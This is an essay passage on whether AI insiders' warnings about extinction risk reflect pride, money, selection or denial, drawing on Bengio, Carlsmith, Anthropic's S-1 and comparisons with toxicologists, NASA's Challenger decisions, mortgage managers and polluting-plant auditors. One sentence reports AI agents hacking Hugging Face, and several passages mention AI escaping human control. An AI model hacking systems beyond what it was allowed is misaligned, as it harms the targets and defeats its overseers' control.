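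Pride in his research could instead have made Bengio more worried about AI, if he overrated his own work. He had spent more than two years on a new way of training neural networks, which he thought might supply the deliberate reasoning that ChatGPT lacked. This was one of his reasons for thinking that human-level AI was close. He may have known better than anyone how promising his method was, or he may have overrated it, as the NeurIPS authors overrated their papers' chances. Bengio wrote that his thinking probably still contained biases, and he asked people on both sides, himself included, to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

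He was harder on himself three years later. In an open letter of October 2026, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, he wrote that he had fallen into "the trap of motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe so that he could carry on with work he loved. In 2023 he had given more weight to how distant human-level AI had seemed. He may have come to understand himself better, or the story may have become simpler with retelling. In both years he was recalling beliefs he had since rejected, so letters or notes from 2019 would be better evidence of what he thought then.

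The philosopher Joe Carlsmith led research on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on the subject, before moving to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. Before he started, he published *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), in which he listed the ways the job might distort his views.

An AI company can be an echo chamber, and Carlsmith thinks people absorb a good deal from those around them. He might also come to depend on the salary, and shares would make him less inclined to push for things that could hurt the business. He expected some pressure on what he said in public too. He had agreed that Anthropic would need to approve only what he wrote about his own work there, but he knew that confidential information, informal pressure and lack of time could still keep him quiet. The public would then hear less of what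 he believes, even if his beliefs stayed the same.

As precautions, he planned to stay in touch with people who held other views, and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. He had also published his main opinions on AI before he joined. He thought AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that he was considerably more worried about it escaping human control than the typical person at Anthropic.

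If Carlsmith gives a much lower figure in a few years, readers will see that he has moved towards his colleagues' view, but they won't know whether he learned something or adapted to his surroundings. He refused to promise that he would learn nothing from his colleagues. That seems right, because such a promise would replace one bias with another.

### Why people build what they fear

In July 2026 Amodei, several of his co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed the open letter on pacing AI development. Two months later, in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked why such people were still building the technology. He complained that they call for restraint and then go back to work, announcing faster progress in a tone close to bragging. He imagined a future species reading their essays to learn what they were thinking, much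 as researchers now read the written reasoning of AI systems, and finding that they kept building while repeatedly saying they shouldn't.

People can sign the letter and keep working without deceiving themselves. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor, whereas a rule that applies to everyone would slow the whole field. Similarly, people can vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money in the meantime. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that the industry might have to pace development, and that Anthropic later backed doing so jointly and lawfully. Companies that agreed to slow down together could currently face antitrust claims, so they have a practical reason to wait for the government.

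Joe Benton, who left Anthropic in August 2026, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that many of his former colleagues are terrified of what they are building. They feel that if their companies stop, less conscientious people will take over, and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Bengio grants that they may also be able to do good by staying, because they have far more information and resources than outsiders.

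Carlsmith thinks the race is the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now. He doesn't think medical or economic benefits could justify the risk, even for someone who cared only about people alive today, because those people would probably do better by waiting a few years for safer methods. Amodei thinks the odds are good and the benefits enormous, so he may weigh this differently. If he does, he could continue without deceiving himself about the danger.

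The justification from the race depends on a small difference between the risk a company adds by making competitors work faster and the risk it removes through safety research and influence on the industry, both of which are uncertain. In an invented example, a company's staff put the risk of catastrophe at 20%. They believe the company adds three percentage points and removes four, so the risk would be 21% without it and they should stay in the race. If the company actually removes only two points, the risk would be 19% without it and they should close it. The staff could be right about the overall risk and still be wrong about whether their company raises or lowers it.

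Self-enhancement could easily produce an error of that size. The managers in Schroeder's puzzle experiments overestimated how much difference they made to their teams, even though they could watch them work. Carlsmith has similar doubts. He feels worse about a world without Anthropic, but says anyone picturing that world should ask what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of any argument that relies on the company doing the right thing when this would badly hurt its business.

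An individual employee faces a similar problem. She may think that leaving would achieve little because a replacement would do the same work, but then staying would achieve little too. If she also thinks that she makes the company safer, she is assuming that the replacement would be less careful or less able. Both thoughts can be true if the replacement would build AI just as quickly but worry about it less. However, she has probably never met this person, and most people think well of their own conscientiousness.

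Companies' public statements contain hints of the own-project exemption. Gold and colleagues quote Amodei telling the *New York Times* in February 2026 that something will go wrong with someone's AI system, then adding, "Hopefully not ours." He was expressing a hope and did not estimate the odds. An Anthropic spokesperson told them that the company builds its models with some of the industry's strongest safeguards, which may be true, but a spokesperson would say so regardless. According to Bengio, each American company believes that it must win because only it will use the technology morally.

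Two Anthropic researchers have been less loyal to their company. Carlsmith felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors, yet he wrote that the company has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing a large part in it. He thinks anyone who works there should face that directly. When OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face in 2026, Benton attributed Anthropic's better record partly to luck. Two men who chose to publish are a small and unrepresentative sample, but both statements would have been unlikely if researchers had a strong tendency to exempt their own projects from their judgements of AI risk.

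Bengio rejects arguments based on the race altogether, because he thinks no country or company is prepared to build such AI safely. If the chance of losing control is the same whoever finishes first, it hardly matters which company does. The careful company can reply that the chances differ a little, or that it would use its lead to slow down. Outsiders could test the claim about slowing down by watching what the company does when it gets well ahead.

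Employees who are afraid of the technology may also find it comforting to believe that nobody can stop the race. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of a mood of resignation at Anthropic, in which people accept the race as a fact and try to make their own work as safe as possible. Someone who believes this can keep her job without feeling responsible for the outcome. The belief may still be correct, and Bengio doubts that governments will act in time. But holding it can help make it true, because people who think restraint is impossible have little reason to organise it.

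Companies' decisions are also hard to interpret. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development of its models if it couldn't control the risks. A company might do that because its leaders fear losing to a less careful rival, or because they have talked themselves out of worrying.

### What those who stay have at stake

Yampolskiy would accept Amodei's description of the pull of money. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that AI could bring in trillions of dollars a year, and that this "glittering prize" makes it very hard for civilisation to restrain the technology at all. Amodei's own financial stake became public on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published its S-1, the document an American company must file before it sells shares to the public.

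Anthropic's seven founders together hold about 1.69 billion shares, which *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) values at about $99.3 billion, based on the price of the most recent private sale. That is about $14 billion each, and *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) says a public offering could double it. The company's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, so the founders have a lot to lose from a pause.

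The founders have promised to give away 80% of these holdings. If they do, each will keep a little under $3 billion at the same price. The pledge is voluntary, they can withdraw it, and they have not committed to a date or to particular recipients. It is still more than most rich people promise, and it weakens the simplest financial explanation, since a founder would live much the same with $3 billion as with $14 billion.

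Keeping the promise would reduce the founders' power very little, however. Through a special share, the seven founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. Each founder can give away up to 98% of the ordinary shares they held when the company went public and still help decide how to vote the special share. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the public can buy only one of the five classes of share.

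The main check on the founders' control is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint a majority of the board. After a close reading of the filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. This arrangement would appeal to a founder who cared more about being important than being rich, but also to one who sincerely feared that ordinary shareholders would demand less caution, so the filing doesn't show which motive the founders have.

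Ordinary employees have a stake too. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* (2026) notes that going public could let them sell shares they have earned. In the comments on Carlsmith's essay, one reader asked why he would take shares, since he would lose money if he ever judged that Anthropic should stop training or releasing a model. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real but decided to take them, partly to give money away and partly for his and his family's security and freedom. He planned to reconsider once he knew the job better.

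An Anthropic employee replied that owning shares hardly affected his decisions, and that he couldn't recall ever thinking about them when he argued for something that would cost the company money. Another reader pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had no reason to take his word for it. He thought he was more biased by his social circle, his secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of being among those who know what is going on. If he is right about himself, giving up all their shares would remove only a small part of an employee's bias.

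Giving shares to charity doesn't remove it either. According to a comment in the same discussion, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar of shares that early employees donate, on up to half their holding. An employee with $1 million in shares who gives away half could direct $2 million to charity. If the share price halved before she gave, and the company's contribution fell with it, she would lose $250,000 and her charities would lose $1 million. A colleague who had the same holding and planned to keep it all would lose $500,000. The employee who donates has more reason to want the company to succeed, and because her reason is a moral one, she may see nothing wrong in letting it influence her.

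Money can't explain every case of worry about AI at these companies. Benton notes that Hubinger, his former manager, had worked on AI risk for almost a decade, starting long before anyone got rich from language models. That fits the selection explanation.

Mowshowitz's reading of the filing also counts against the claim that talk of extinction is a sales pitch. If it were one, Anthropic should have talked about extinction most when asking investors for money. Mowshowitz found that the company instead mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger, and tries to sound as much like a normal business as its sense of mission allows. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors unless it achieves the development Coxon and Hubinger most fear, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

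The result doesn't rule out the sales-pitch theory, because lawyers shape such documents and investors can also read Amodei's essays. But it is hard to see why a company that relied on fear to attract capital would play it down in them. Stressing danger when addressing the public and opportunity when addressing investors fits the earlier finding that people lean towards whichever case they have to argue. The result doesn't show whether anyone at Anthropic has come to believe the calmer version.

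### Whether leaving can also be heroic

People who resign over the danger of AI usually give something up, so resigning is better evidence of sincerity than writing an essay. BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon left the AI industry altogether. Benton stayed in the field and moved to METR.

An employee who resigns a month before receiving $2 million in shares gives up far more than one who already has her shares and can keep them. The second might even go on profiting from the company she has condemned. Benton doesn't say what he gave up, so readers can't tell which case is closer to his.

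Leaving can also bring rewards. Coxon's post drew a kind of attention that almost no researcher gets for a technical paper, and someone who publicly refuses to take part in a catastrophe can find meaning in a story where they are the hero. A researcher might give up shares to feel significant and still be sincere. Resigning at a financial loss is therefore better evidence that a researcher isn't greedy than that they aren't vain. A wish for significance wouldn't make the warning false, and the worry may still have come first.

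Some details of these two cases are evidence against vanity. Coxon had no new company or project to promote. He also could not have counted on reaching so many people, since similar posts by others had reached far fewer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that his post differed in that important staff who still worked at Anthropic endorsed what he said. Benton had planned to explain his departure at some point and did so sooner because of Coxon. He asks for fairly dull things, such as stricter incident reporting and independent assessments, and writes that no single organisation can solve the problem.

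Anthropic began with resignations of this kind. Its founders left OpenAI because they were worried about safety, and set up a company that they argued would be more responsible. They could not have known that this would make them billionaires, but it gave them a decisive role in developing the technology they were worried about. People who leave one project for good reasons can later make an exception for their next one. Coxon now accuses Anthropic, among other companies, of gambling with people's lives.

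Bengio's open letter raises the same difficulty. He asks researchers who put safety first to leave the leading companies and invites them to join LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work, that it plans to raise billions more, and that he has never been more confident of being on a path to AI that stays under human control. He tells readers that LawZero still needs time and "people like you".

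Bengio has no shareholders, and he says he gave up a comfortable view of his life's work. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (2026), he had complained that companies admit the risk of catastrophe, offer no convincing technical solution, and say they are locked in a race. In the letter, he describes LawZero as being in a race too, "to avoid catastrophic loss of control". His method may be better than theirs, and a non-profit has less reason to hurry. But he is still a founder who thinks everyone else's AI is dangerous and his own is promising, and the own-project exemption would make him think so even if he were wrong.

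Unpublicized resignations may be the most informative. An engineer who leaves an AI company because she is frightened, tells only her manager, and takes a lower-paid job at a hospital gets no audience and no heroic role. If companies asked departing staff for their reasons in confidence, and an independent body published the totals, the public would learn how many people give up income because of their fears without seeking attention for it.

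## How insiders in other industries judged the dangers of their own work

Chemical companies, nuclear laboratories, NASA and Wall Street, like AI companies, have employed people who knew a subject well and had a stake in thinking it safe. Researchers have compared some of these people's judgements with those of similar experts who had less at stake. They have compared others with later events, which nobody can yet do with forecasts of human extinction from AI.

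### Toxicologists and animal tests

Companies test chemicals on rats and mice, and toxicologists then judge what the results mean for people. For *Intuitive Toxicology*, Neil, Malmfors and Slovic surveyed 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology. (The full study appeared in 1992 under Neil's former surname, Kraus.) One question was whether evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals makes it reasonably certain that the chemical will cause cancer in humans. Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues put the same question to 150 Canadian toxicologists in *Intuitive Toxicology II* and to 312 British ones in *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (1996).

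| Toxicologists who agreed | Industry | Universities | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22% | 49% | 53% |
| Canada | 42% | 58% | 56% |
| Britain | 30% | 39% | 35% |

The gap between toxicologists in industry and those in universities was 27 percentage points in the United States, 16 in Canada and 10 in Britain. Only about 116 industry toxicologists and 82 academics took part in Britain, so the British gap could easily be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain gaps in the same direction in all three countries.

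The toxicologists in industry didn't distrust animal tests in general. In Canada, 68% of them agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, compared with 72% in universities. When the question was about a study that had found cancer, agreement was 26 points lower in industry but only 13 lower in universities. British toxicologists in industry had more confidence than academics in animal tests generally (52% to 37%), but less in a test that had found cancer.

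This looks a lot like an engineer examining an unwelcome result more critically than a welcome one. But people could also have reached these answers honestly. About 86% of the British toxicologists thought that animal cancer studies overestimate the risk to humans, because some effects occur only at high doses. Anyone who believes that should trust a reassuring result more than an alarming one. Toxicologists in industry also had more experience with testing, so they may have seen more false alarms.

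The groups also differed in their share of women, but that can't explain much of the gap. Women rated most hazards as riskier than men did, and they made up 38% of the British academics and 23% of the British respondents in industry. Even if women had agreed 20 percentage points more often than men on the cancer question, the difference in their share would have produced a gap of only three points.

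Selection could explain more of the difference. British academics were much more likely than toxicologists in industry to see a moderate or high risk in prescription drugs and chemical pollution at work, as one would expect if people defend their employers' products. But they were also much more likely to see such a risk in alcohol and suntanning, which chemical companies have no obvious interest in defending. Perhaps people who worry less about risks of all kinds are more willing to work in the chemical industry, and would have given similar answers when they were students. None of these surveys followed people from before they were hired, so none can separate selection from the effect of the job.

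Mertz, Slovic and Purchase (1998), in *Judgments of Chemical Risks*, surveyed 19 senior managers at a major British chemical company. The managers saw less risk in chemicals than British toxicologists as a whole did. Their views were similar to those of toxicologists in industry and government, but not to those of academic toxicologists. The similarity to government toxicologists is hard to explain if company pay causes the difference, but a survey of 19 managers from one company is weak evidence for any conclusion.

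Being further from the industry did not make people more accurate. In Canada, 82% of the public agreed with the statement about cancer, compared with 51% of toxicologists. The public also tended to treat exposure to a harmful chemical as dangerous at any dose. If researchers had compared industry toxicologists only with the public, they would have mistaken much of the toxicologists' expertise for bias. Researchers who compare AI developers only with the public could easily make the same mistake.

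Like toxicologists, AI developers have to judge from artificial tests how something will behave in the world, so they have similar room to explain away bad results. But toxicologists can eventually check some of their judgements against cancer rates among exposed people, and nobody would be left to check AI developers' judgements after human extinction.

### Scientists and radiation

Scientists' views of nuclear risk were also linked to who employed them. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers and found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear energy and nuclear waste than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists at universities or in state and local government tended to see more risk than those working as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private research laboratories.

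So the gap between employers wasn't only due to some of them hiring more physicists. But controlling for field removes only part of the selection effect, because a physicist who distrusts nuclear power may choose not to work at a nuclear laboratory.

For *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards*, Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006) surveyed 872 scientists and engineers at four US national laboratories and 865 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has often raised concerns about nuclear safety. All of those compared had a master's degree or a doctorate. The researchers asked how small doses of radiation affect the risk of cancer, on which the evidence was inconclusive. Under the threshold model, doses below a certain level do almost no harm. Under the linear model, harm is proportional to the dose, however small. Under a third model, small doses are disproportionately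 harmful.

Among the laboratory staff, 70% thought the threshold model, the least worrying of the three, was the most likely, as did 48% of the Union's members. In 2005 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence for the linear model had become stronger, though uncertainties remained. If the committee was right, the most common answer in both groups understated the danger, and the laboratory staff gave it more often.

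People join a campaigning group because they already agree with it, so that 22-point gap doesn't measure the effect of working at a laboratory. Barke and colleagues name this selection as a likely cause of the gap, along with the influence of peers and perhaps the interests of the organisations.

They then asked which model the government should use to set safety standards. About half of each group chose a more cautious model than the one they believed, and fewer than 1% chose a less cautious one. The laboratory staff were slightly more likely than the Union's members to choose a more cautious model (53% against 50%). A person who thinks a danger is small may still want strict rules, so support for strict rules is weak evidence of what someone believes.

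Asking AI researchers the same two questions would help separate their forecasts from their caution. The radiation scientists could separate the two when asked about both.

### Engineers, managers and the Space Shuttle

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas in one of its booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to its report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and managers gave the lowest.

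The managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, which meant that NASA could launch one every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA lost two in the 135 flights it made before the programme ended in 2011. The chance of losing at least two in that many flights would have been about 39% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

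Estimates for the main engines alone varied at least as much.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure due to the main engines |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Rocketdyne's engineers, who had built the engine, thought it more than 30 times as reliable as Marshall's engineers did. The independent engineer had the least to defend and gave the highest estimate of the risk of failure, but he may have been too pessimistic. The main engines never caused the loss of a shuttle in 135 flights. If his estimate had been right, the chance of that record would have been only 7% to 26%, though NASA also kept improving the engines.

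Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have knowingly exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to protect their funding. Or they may have believed the figure, which would mean they had failed to learn what their own engineers thought.

He also described how NASA relaxed its standards. Hot gas had eroded the O-rings on earlier flights. In one case the erosion went a third as deep as the cut that had made a ring fail in an experiment, and officials called this "a safety factor of three". But the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant the design wasn't working as intended. NASA also came to count a turbine blade in the engines as a failure only if it had broken completely, whereas the US aviation regulator counts a cracked blade as a failure.

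The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the same events for years but concluded that the accident was the result of "mistake, not misconduct". In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls checking three controversial decisions against NASA's procedures and finding that the supposed rule violations had followed the rules. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* quotes her as saying that the commission's report made the culprits seem to be "amoral, calculating managers".

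Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance, meaning that people inside an organisation gradually come to treat as normal what an outsider would see as a warning. When a shuttle returned with slight damage to a seal, engineers analysed the damage, judged it acceptable, and used that judgement as the starting point for the next decision. This process did not depend on anyone wanting the seals to be safe. Bénabou, by contrast, uses Challenger to illustrate the collective denial in his model.

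The philosopher Robert Allinson, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objects that Vaughan reduces the decision to launch Challenger to business as usual. This objection has some force, because the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against it. They feared that the cold would affect the seals, but NASA's managers went ahead. Vaughan could reply that these managers had heard worries about the seals before, and that every earlier flight had come back.

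Routine and wishful thinking are hard to tell apart here, because both would make people relax their standards after a series of successes. The shuttle's flight software had also worked well for years, yet Feynman found no decline in how carefully NASA checked it. The software team's routine included a separate group whose job was to find fault, and who tested each program as a sceptical customer would. The staff treated any mistake found at that stage as very serious, and there had been only about six. They worked for the same agency, with the same need to please Congress, so those pressures don't always lower standards.

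An AI company could repeat NASA's mistake even if its staff were frightened of AI. If it released five systems with a known fault and nothing terrible happened, it might stop treating the fault as a reason to delay the sixth. But Feynman could check the managers' estimate against nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed, and people who forecast extinction from AI have no such record. The hierarchy also looks different, since NASA's managers were far more confident than its engineers, whereas Amodei has published a long essay about how AI could go wrong.

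### Mortgage managers and their own houses

NASA's managers may not have believed their own figure. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) studied what people in finance believed without relying on their own accounts. House prices in 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30% over the next five years. Banks had encouraged the boom by bundling mortgages and selling them to investors, a practice called securitisation. Many people later assumed the bankers who did this had seen the crash coming and carried on because of their bonuses.

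If securitisation managers had expected the housing crash, they should at least have protected themselves. A home is a large part of most people's wealth, and bonuses gave them no reason to overpay for one. The study sampled 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a securitisation conference held in early 2006, and used public records to trace every home they had bought or sold.

These managers also had large bonuses to spend, so they might have bought houses even if they were nervous about prices. The researchers therefore compared them with 400 analysts who followed large companies outside housebuilding. The analysts worked for similar firms and also did well in the boom years, but had no special knowledge of housing. To represent wealthy people in general, the researchers also used 400 lawyers who didn't specialise in property, matched to the managers by age and place of work.

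Cheng and colleagues looked for several signs that the managers knew a crash was coming. Managers who knew might have sold homes beforehand, or at least avoided buying second homes or moving somewhere more expensive. Their housing investments might have done better than those of the other groups. They might also have bought cheaper homes relative to their incomes, since a crash would threaten their jobs.

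None of these signs appeared. The managers bought more second homes and more expensive homes during the boom than the comparison groups did, and their investments did significantly worse. Managers who sold mortgage securities did particularly badly, as did those at firms whose shares later performed poorly. The average price of the homes the managers bought rose slightly relative to their income during the boom, as it did for the analysts. After the crash, managers who lost their jobs were much more likely to sell a home than analysts who lost theirs, which suggests the managers had expected their high incomes to last.

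The result suggests that the managers were sincerely mistaken. A manager who knew about the bubble and kept quiet for the sake of her bonus would have had no reason to buy a second house at the top of the market. She could have bet against housing in ways the records don't show, but this was difficult and expensive at the time. The study therefore suggests that most of these managers didn't expect house prices to fall across the whole country, but they may still have known that many of the riskiest mortgages they sold were bad.

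The study also doesn't show that selling mortgages made anyone optimistic. People who were already optimistic about housing may have been more eager to work in the business. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers add that some firms may have preferred to hire over-optimistic people, because it costs less to motivate someone who already believes in the product. An AI company might prefer enthusiasts for the same reason.

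House purchases would be a poor test of whether AI insiders fear extinction, because it makes little difference whether someone owns a house or shares if everyone is going to die. But comparing house purchases with income could test whether insiders believe another common claim, that AI will soon do most of programmers' work. An engineer who believes this about her own job should hesitate to take out a mortgage she can repay only by earning her present salary for 25 years. Researchers could compare her with engineers on similar pay at technology companies that don't develop AI, though they would have to allow for any shares she expects to make her rich.

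### Changing who pays the auditor

So far, every comparison has involved people who chose their jobs. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan came closer to isolating the effect of a financial stake with an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). The state required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a high figure risked losing a customer.

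The researchers worked with the state regulator to put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. The regulator's scheme randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors checked the auditors by repeating some of their measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept the old system.

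Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit, though the true figure was often above it. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favourable report.

Plants were randomly assigned to the old or new rules, so selection can't explain this difference. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. But the researchers changed several things together, so we can't tell from the overall result how much was due to plants no longer choosing their auditors and how much to auditors' fear of being checked.

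The experiment also measured what auditors reported, which may not be what they believed. An auditor who writes down a false reading probably knows the true one or has avoided taking it, which is closer to lying than to motivated reasoning. Of the cases here, the Gujarat experiment is the best evidence that a stake changes what people say about a danger, and the case of the mortgage managers is the best evidence that insiders can be wrong without lying.

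AI companies also pay some of the outsiders who assess their systems, which could create a similar conflict of interest. In Gujarat, a second inspector could check whether an auditor had been honest by measuring emissions from the same chimney. Inspectors could also check the answers to narrow questions about an AI system, such as how often it gives out dangerous instructions, but they have no instrument for measuring the chance of human extinction.

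### The certainty trough

The engineers Feynman spoke to were less sure of the shuttle than their managers were. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a similar pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance based partly on interviews with people who had worked on it. Those who produced the evidence about a missile's accuracy knew how many assumptions it relied on, and had doubts. People who supported the programme but only used the results were the most confident. Opponents of the programme and supporters of rival weapons were also sceptical. MacKenzie called this the "certainty trough", because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology would dip in the middle.

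If people involved with an AI company behave like MacKenzie's missile experts, its sales staff, investors and enthusiastic customers would be more certain that a system is safe than the researchers who train and test it. A researcher may be unsure whether her tests would detect a dangerous system, while a salesman who has read only the summary thinks the company has dealt with the problem.

Uncertainty could account for some of the alarm among AI insiders without any vanity. A person who doesn't know whether a system is safe can't honestly put the chance of disaster near zero, and may estimate 10% for that reason alone. The same uncertainty should keep her from putting the chance near 100%. Amodei complains that people who don't build AI trust tidy theories of doom too much, and Hubinger admits that his company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Both statements fit this explanation.

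MacKenzie's trough is a sketch of a pattern he noticed, however, and people close to a technology aren't always the most doubtful about it. Rocketdyne's engineers were closer to the shuttle's engine than Marshall's were, and much more confident in it. When British toxicologists judged a set of animal studies, those who had worked more with animals tended to see slightly stronger evidence of cancer, perhaps because they trusted a method they used themselves. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who spent years among climate modellers, argued in 2005 that some of them were too attached to their models to see the faults, and that scientists who worked with observations were often better critics.

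One difference may be that Rocketdyne's engineers were judging a product with their company's name on it. A researcher at an AI company both produces the evidence and has a stake in the result, so she has reasons for doubt and for confidence, and the trough doesn't predict which will be stronger.

### Why AI insiders sound more alarmed

In most of these cases, the people with a stake played down the danger. Industry toxicologists, NASA's managers and Gujarat's auditors gave more reassuring answers than people with less to lose. The mortgage managers bought houses as if there were no danger. Many AI insiders, by contrast, say their technology could kill everyone.

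AI researchers who fear the technology they work on may be right, and have evidence too strong to play down. But the industries also recruit differently. Anthropic's founders started the company because they were worried about AI, and its reputation attracts others who share that worry, whereas few people join a pesticide company because they fear pesticides. If selection explains why toxicologists who are less worried about chemicals work in industry, it could also explain why frightened researchers work at some AI companies.

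A pesticide is worse if it causes cancer, and a shuttle is worse if it explodes, but an AI system capable of overpowering humanity could presumably also do a great deal of valuable work. An AI developer can therefore warn about her technology without belittling it, which a chemist can't easily do. This is the comparison's strongest support for the self-importance hypothesis, but it shows only that alarm is compatible with pride, not that pride causes alarm.

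The insiders were also judging different things. The auditors reported on plants already running, and NASA's managers estimated the reliability of a vehicle they were about to launch. AI insiders' most frightening warnings are mostly about future systems, and often about the whole industry. An insider could sincerely fear superintelligence and still be as complacent as NASA's managers about the system her own company is releasing next week.

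Researchers could test this with a survey like the toxicologists'. They could ask staff at several AI companies how much they trust a particular kind of safety test. They could then tell some of them that the test had found a serious danger in their own company's system, tell others that it had found the same danger in a competitor's, and ask again. If the staff respond as the industry toxicologists did, those told about a danger in their own company's system will lose more trust in the test.

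## Surveys of AI insiders and the public on dangers and benefits

The toxicologists were easy to compare because they shared a profession and differed mainly in who employed them. Most surveys of AI researchers compare them with the public, and the two groups differ in knowledge, income and interests as well as in what they have at stake. The answers can still be evidence against some explanations. The self-importance hypothesis predicts that insiders expect both more harm and more good than other people do, while the denial hypothesis predicts that they expect less harm.

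### Expected benefits

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London emailed a survey to 99,516 people who had recently written papers on AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The team analysed replies from 4,260 people, about 4% of those invited. Of those who replied, 77% worked at universities or other research organisations, so most don't build AI for a company.

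The researchers were much more positive than the British public, whom the Office for National Statistics had asked about the same balance of risks and benefits in 2023. The 87% in the table below includes researchers who thought the risks and benefits were balanced. Fifteen percent of the public gave no opinion, compared with 4% of researchers. Among people who gave one, about 91% of researchers and 67% of the public thought the benefits at least matched the risks, which reduces the gap from 30 points to 24.

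The gap looks at least as wide in the United States. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,013 US-based AI experts with 5,410 adults from a nationally representative panel, whom Pew Research Center surveyed in August 2024. Press reports such as *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) and one by eWeek emphasised how much more hopeful the experts were.

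| Opinion | AI researchers or experts | Public | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh or balance the risks | 87% | 57% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| Risks outweigh the benefits | 9% | 28% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% | O'Donovan and colleagues |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% | *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* |
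| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | McClain and colleagues |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% | McClain and colleagues |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% | eWeek |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% | eWeek |

The American experts were more confident that AI would benefit them than that it would be good for the country, though the two questions were worded differently. AI experts have more to gain than most people, because demand for their skills grows as AI spreads. An expert could be right about her own prospects and still be too quick to assume that other people will benefit too.

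Researchers and the public agreed much more about harms. O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of possible harms taken from a survey of the British public. Both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The fourth most common choice was worse customer service among the public and reduced social contact among researchers. This is mild evidence against the idea that insiders have a grander or rosier picture of the dangers than the public does. But people can rank harms in the same order while disagreeing about how bad they will be, and both groups had to choose from a list written for a survey of the public.

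### Seeing high risks and high benefits together

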